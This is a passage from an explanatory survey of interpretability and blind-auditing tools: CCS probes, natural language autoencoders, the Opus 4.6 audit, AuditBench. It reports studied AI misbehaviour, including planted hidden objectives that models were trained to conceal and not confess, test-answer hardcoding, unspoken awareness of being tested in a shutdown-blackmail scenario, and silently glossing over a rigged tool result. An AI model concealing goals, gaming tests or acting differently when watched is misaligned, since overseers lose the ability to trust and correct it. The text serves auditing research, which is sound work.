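The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that the probe can be linear. They do show that the objective can't be what makes CCS find truth. If CCS does find truth, the reason must be which features are easiest to find in the activations.

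#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked it whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the ordinary prompts, CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data identified the sentiment well. With the extra words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The standard methods had learned to separate the prompts by their last word, and so had many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting point.

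A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt contained examples of Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, followed by a question about a new text without her view. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, while the other methods mostly still predicted the right one.

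The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and for a model trained to follow instructions, it had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear. The experiments show that a good score on ordinary data isn't enough to call the result "knowledge", but the distractions were too strong to show how often CCS fails on such data, where its accuracy was respectable. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. That older method ignores the consistency rule, so the rule was probably contributing little.

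Farquhar and colleagues expect better rules to have a similar problem. A language model has to predict text by people with many beliefs, and a believer in astrology can be as consistent as an astronomer. A good representation of someone else's beliefs may therefore pass any logical test that the model's own knowledge passes. They also caution that the "Alice" probe might track her opinion, as its label suggests, or might only track whether "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt repeats the word used earlier.

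Model diffing is also biased toward whatever is prominent. Ranking latents by how much their activation rose puts large changes first, whatever they concern. Steering rules out many irrelevant candidates, but only for a behaviour that someone can measure. A counterpart to the banana test would give one model both a prominent, harmless change, such as answering in tables, and a subtle one, such as preferring a brand of printer. The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder study don't test whether a prominent change hides a subtle one, because each had only one planted change.

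## Written readouts of activations and blind audits

CCS and model diffing both produce a direction or a latent that someone still has to name. Other tools use verbalization, in which a language model describes activations in ordinary text. The description can cover any concept, so nobody has to draw up a concept list or find a theme in a latent's top examples. But language models can write a fluent description from very little evidence, so readers may mistake a guess for a finding.

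### How natural language autoencoders work

The most prominent of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of latents. A verbalizer turns the activations at one token into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into activations without seeing the originals. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

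Training works as follows:

1. Record the target's activations h at many tokens in one layer, and scale each set to length one.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages and write down what a language model might be thinking about where each passage ends. Teach the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
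3. Have the verbalizer write several new descriptions of each h, and have the reconstructor turn each description into an estimate ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that descriptions with a smaller error become more likely. At the same time, train the reconstructor to reduce the error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in step 2.

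The researchers measure success by explained variance, where 1 is perfect. Step 2 alone reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic considers an explanation good if the activations can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction only shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations. Text can do this without describing them, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. Some early NLAs trained without step 2 did drift towards garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Step 2 keeps the text readable, but it also starts the verbalizer with one model's guesses about another's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

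### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The message contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

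The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on the NLA, but only retraining without those examples would prove that they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to an output, supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and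 had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion has less support because the graphs concern where the answer came from, not what the model intended.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to steer the model. In a toy test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers took the explanation at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two outputs produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction. Because the edit did not add a request for odd numbers, it probably worked by changing how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

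#### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Would this change your answer?* whether an NLA was needed to come up with these ideas. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For every behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts. For the language switching, it was one model's first hypothesis in nine out of ten attempts and the other's in three out of ten.

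The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included hints. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, and the early mentions of Russian helped identify it. Still, the published cases are weak evidence that NLAs find explanations nobody would have thought of.

#### Unspoken awareness of a test

The audit's most important finding concerned whether the model detected that it was being tested, since a model that detects a test may behave better than in normal use. In one test, the model receives information that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

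To measure this, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the explanations. They counted a response as aware if the grader flagged at least one explanation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the tested model's output never expressed suspicion.

They chose 5% because the grader had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. With so few sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Because a flag on any of 50 tokens makes the whole response count as aware, a grader that wrongly flags one explanation in 1,000 will flag about 5% of responses. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so a response can count as aware because it discusses testing, even if the model doesn't believe a test is under way.

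Stronger evidence comes from experiments expected to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Steering the model towards representations of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away from them lowered it. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, although some of the differences could be noise.

The measure therefore tracks something related to testing, but these experiments don't fully separate belief from topic. The steering direction came from prompts that mentioned testing, and the rewriting removed exam-like wording that a verbalizer could pick up on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, and recommend it for comparisons rather than as an estimate of how strongly the model believes something. Karvonen and colleagues also point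 out that auditors already suspect evaluation awareness when they start. Because the NLA supported an existing idea here, the difference between belief and topic is especially important.

### Whose knowledge is in the text?

A verbalizer is itself a language model. If it describes activations from a passage about France and mentions the euro, the target model may have been representing the euro, or the verbalizer may have recognised France and added the euro from its own knowledge.

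*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two methods older than NLAs. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts activations into a model without further training. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations.

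| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. The verbalizers did get some information from the activations, since they had no other access to the text. But a model with no access to the target can answer these questions just as well, even though earlier studies used performance on them as evidence that verbalizers reveal what the target knows.

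The researchers then invented people, gave them attributes such as a favourite food, and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalizers had no access to these biographies. When the attributes fitted the names' apparent origins, LIT identified the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the attributes were made up as well as the people, both methods scored zero on every question.

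Also training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies raised LIT's average to 24%. But the same verbalizer averaged 27% with activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the biographies, so its answers evidently came from its own training. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers could have been correct by chance. A linear probe on the trained target averaged only 25%, so it is also unclear how much a better method could have read from the activations.

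An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two should store much the same facts. The verbalizer's text is therefore less likely to contain facts the target lacks, but it is harder to tell whether a fact was active at a given token or came from the verbalizer's own weights.

### False details and good reconstructions

NLA explanations often contain plainly false details, which researchers call confabulation. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading explanations for their themes.

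In September, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They took explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, split them into individual claims, and had a language model check each claim against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Even so, a model that saw only the explanation picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

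The error rate may include true claims, because the judge checks claims against the text, not the activations. The judge would mark "The model suspects a test" as unsupported unless the text mentioned a test, even if the claim were true. But an invented name or quotation is an error however the rate is interpreted, and someone who sees many of those has less reason to trust the claims that nobody can check.

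#### Why training doesn't remove them

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from a released NLA, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and ran the altered text through the reconstructor. The reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test misses many of them. But paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist. If so, training would do little to correct a wrong name.

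False statements in an explanation can help the reconstructor. In artificial data where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The reconstructor relied on certain false statements as signals, which a separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction.

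*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well an autoencoder's reconstructor could match explanations to activations. The reconstructor selected the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The study treated the autoencoder's own explanation as the true version, but such explanations usually contain errors already, so the test measures whether the reconstructor detects one more.

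#### A different reward

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. Suppose that activations can point right, left, up or down with equal probability, and that an explanation correctly says "horizontal". The average of right and left is zero, just like the average of all four directions. In general, the smallest expected error for activations of length one is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Here the error is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the standard reward gives no credit for a true and informative statement.

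Their version, Flow-NLA, also shows the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbalizer gets a reward for it. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

| Target | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
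| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful for classifying the source text. Despite the improvement, most claims are still unsupported. The new reward gives credit for true information that the old one ignored, but it doesn't necessarily penalise false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

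### The 2025 auditing game

Someone who reads a confabulated explanation can usually find a phrase that fits what they expected. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. This makes it harder for investigators to confirm their own expectations, because the first group knows the behaviour and can tell when their answer is wrong.

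In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. They had trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a system that grades answers during training. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams discovered the hidden objective. This shows that people can find such a goal without knowing it beforehand, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would.

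People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so later studies gave the same task to AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search the training data, which an outside auditor might not have.

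Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text and gave them to a new agent. With the NLA, the agent could find the root cause without access to training data. In a typical run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

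The agent's expectations also affected its search. When it could search all the training data, it assumed the problem came from the later stages and looked mostly there. It did better with access to only the early data, where it soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents.

Although the agent wasn't given the answer, the people who built its tools knew it. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. They also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. Both choices are defensible, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

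This NLA's verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it already contained information about the invented study. This may not matter for an audit, because that information could only have come from the target. But to claim that the target's activations represented the study while it wrote a recipe, the researchers would need a control. They could give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary model writing the same recipe and count how often the text still mentioned reward models.

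### AuditBench

Auditing a single model can't show which tools work in general. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. The milder one showed the model good answers, and the tougher one also penalised confessions.

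An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
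| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Five tools that do, including SAEs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, they made the agent slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

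SAEs did help in one case. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with chat and an SAE, after latents about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. The researchers had developed and adjusted their tools on this model and 11 others, so the tools may do worse on a new model.

#### Useful evidence that didn't help

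Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the agent's results. One model wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE produced latents about the input and output format of programming problems, a good clue, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

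Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why adding a helper made such a difference.

Grading a tool only on whether its output mentions the planted behaviour would reveal none of these problems. The grader knows what to look for, so the latents about programming formats would seem like a success.

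### Planted and natural behaviours

Blind audits hide the planted behaviour from investigators and count failures as well as successes. However, an investigator who gets ten guesses can name the behaviour by luck. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by grading each list of guesses against a behaviour planted in a different model.

Even with blinded investigators, AuditBench tests for 14 problems that Sheshadri and colleagues could imagine, so the benchmark is itself a list of expected concepts. If an agent found a real problem that nobody had planted, its report would count as a failure unless it also named the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have such problems, because they didn't remove existing quirks from the original model.

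Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural mistakes, because narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current conversation. If a model was trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is often in the prompt itself, so the concepts involved don't look out of place.

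Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on natural behaviours of this kind. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

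NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs all failed to improve on reading the conversation alone, both for the two target models and for agents from three companies. Three of the study's four authors had also worked on NLAs, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the negative result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's text described the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

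The study covers only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and the agent was told which behaviour to explain. The auditing game, in which the NLA did help the agent, was a different task because the agent had not been told what was wrong with the model.
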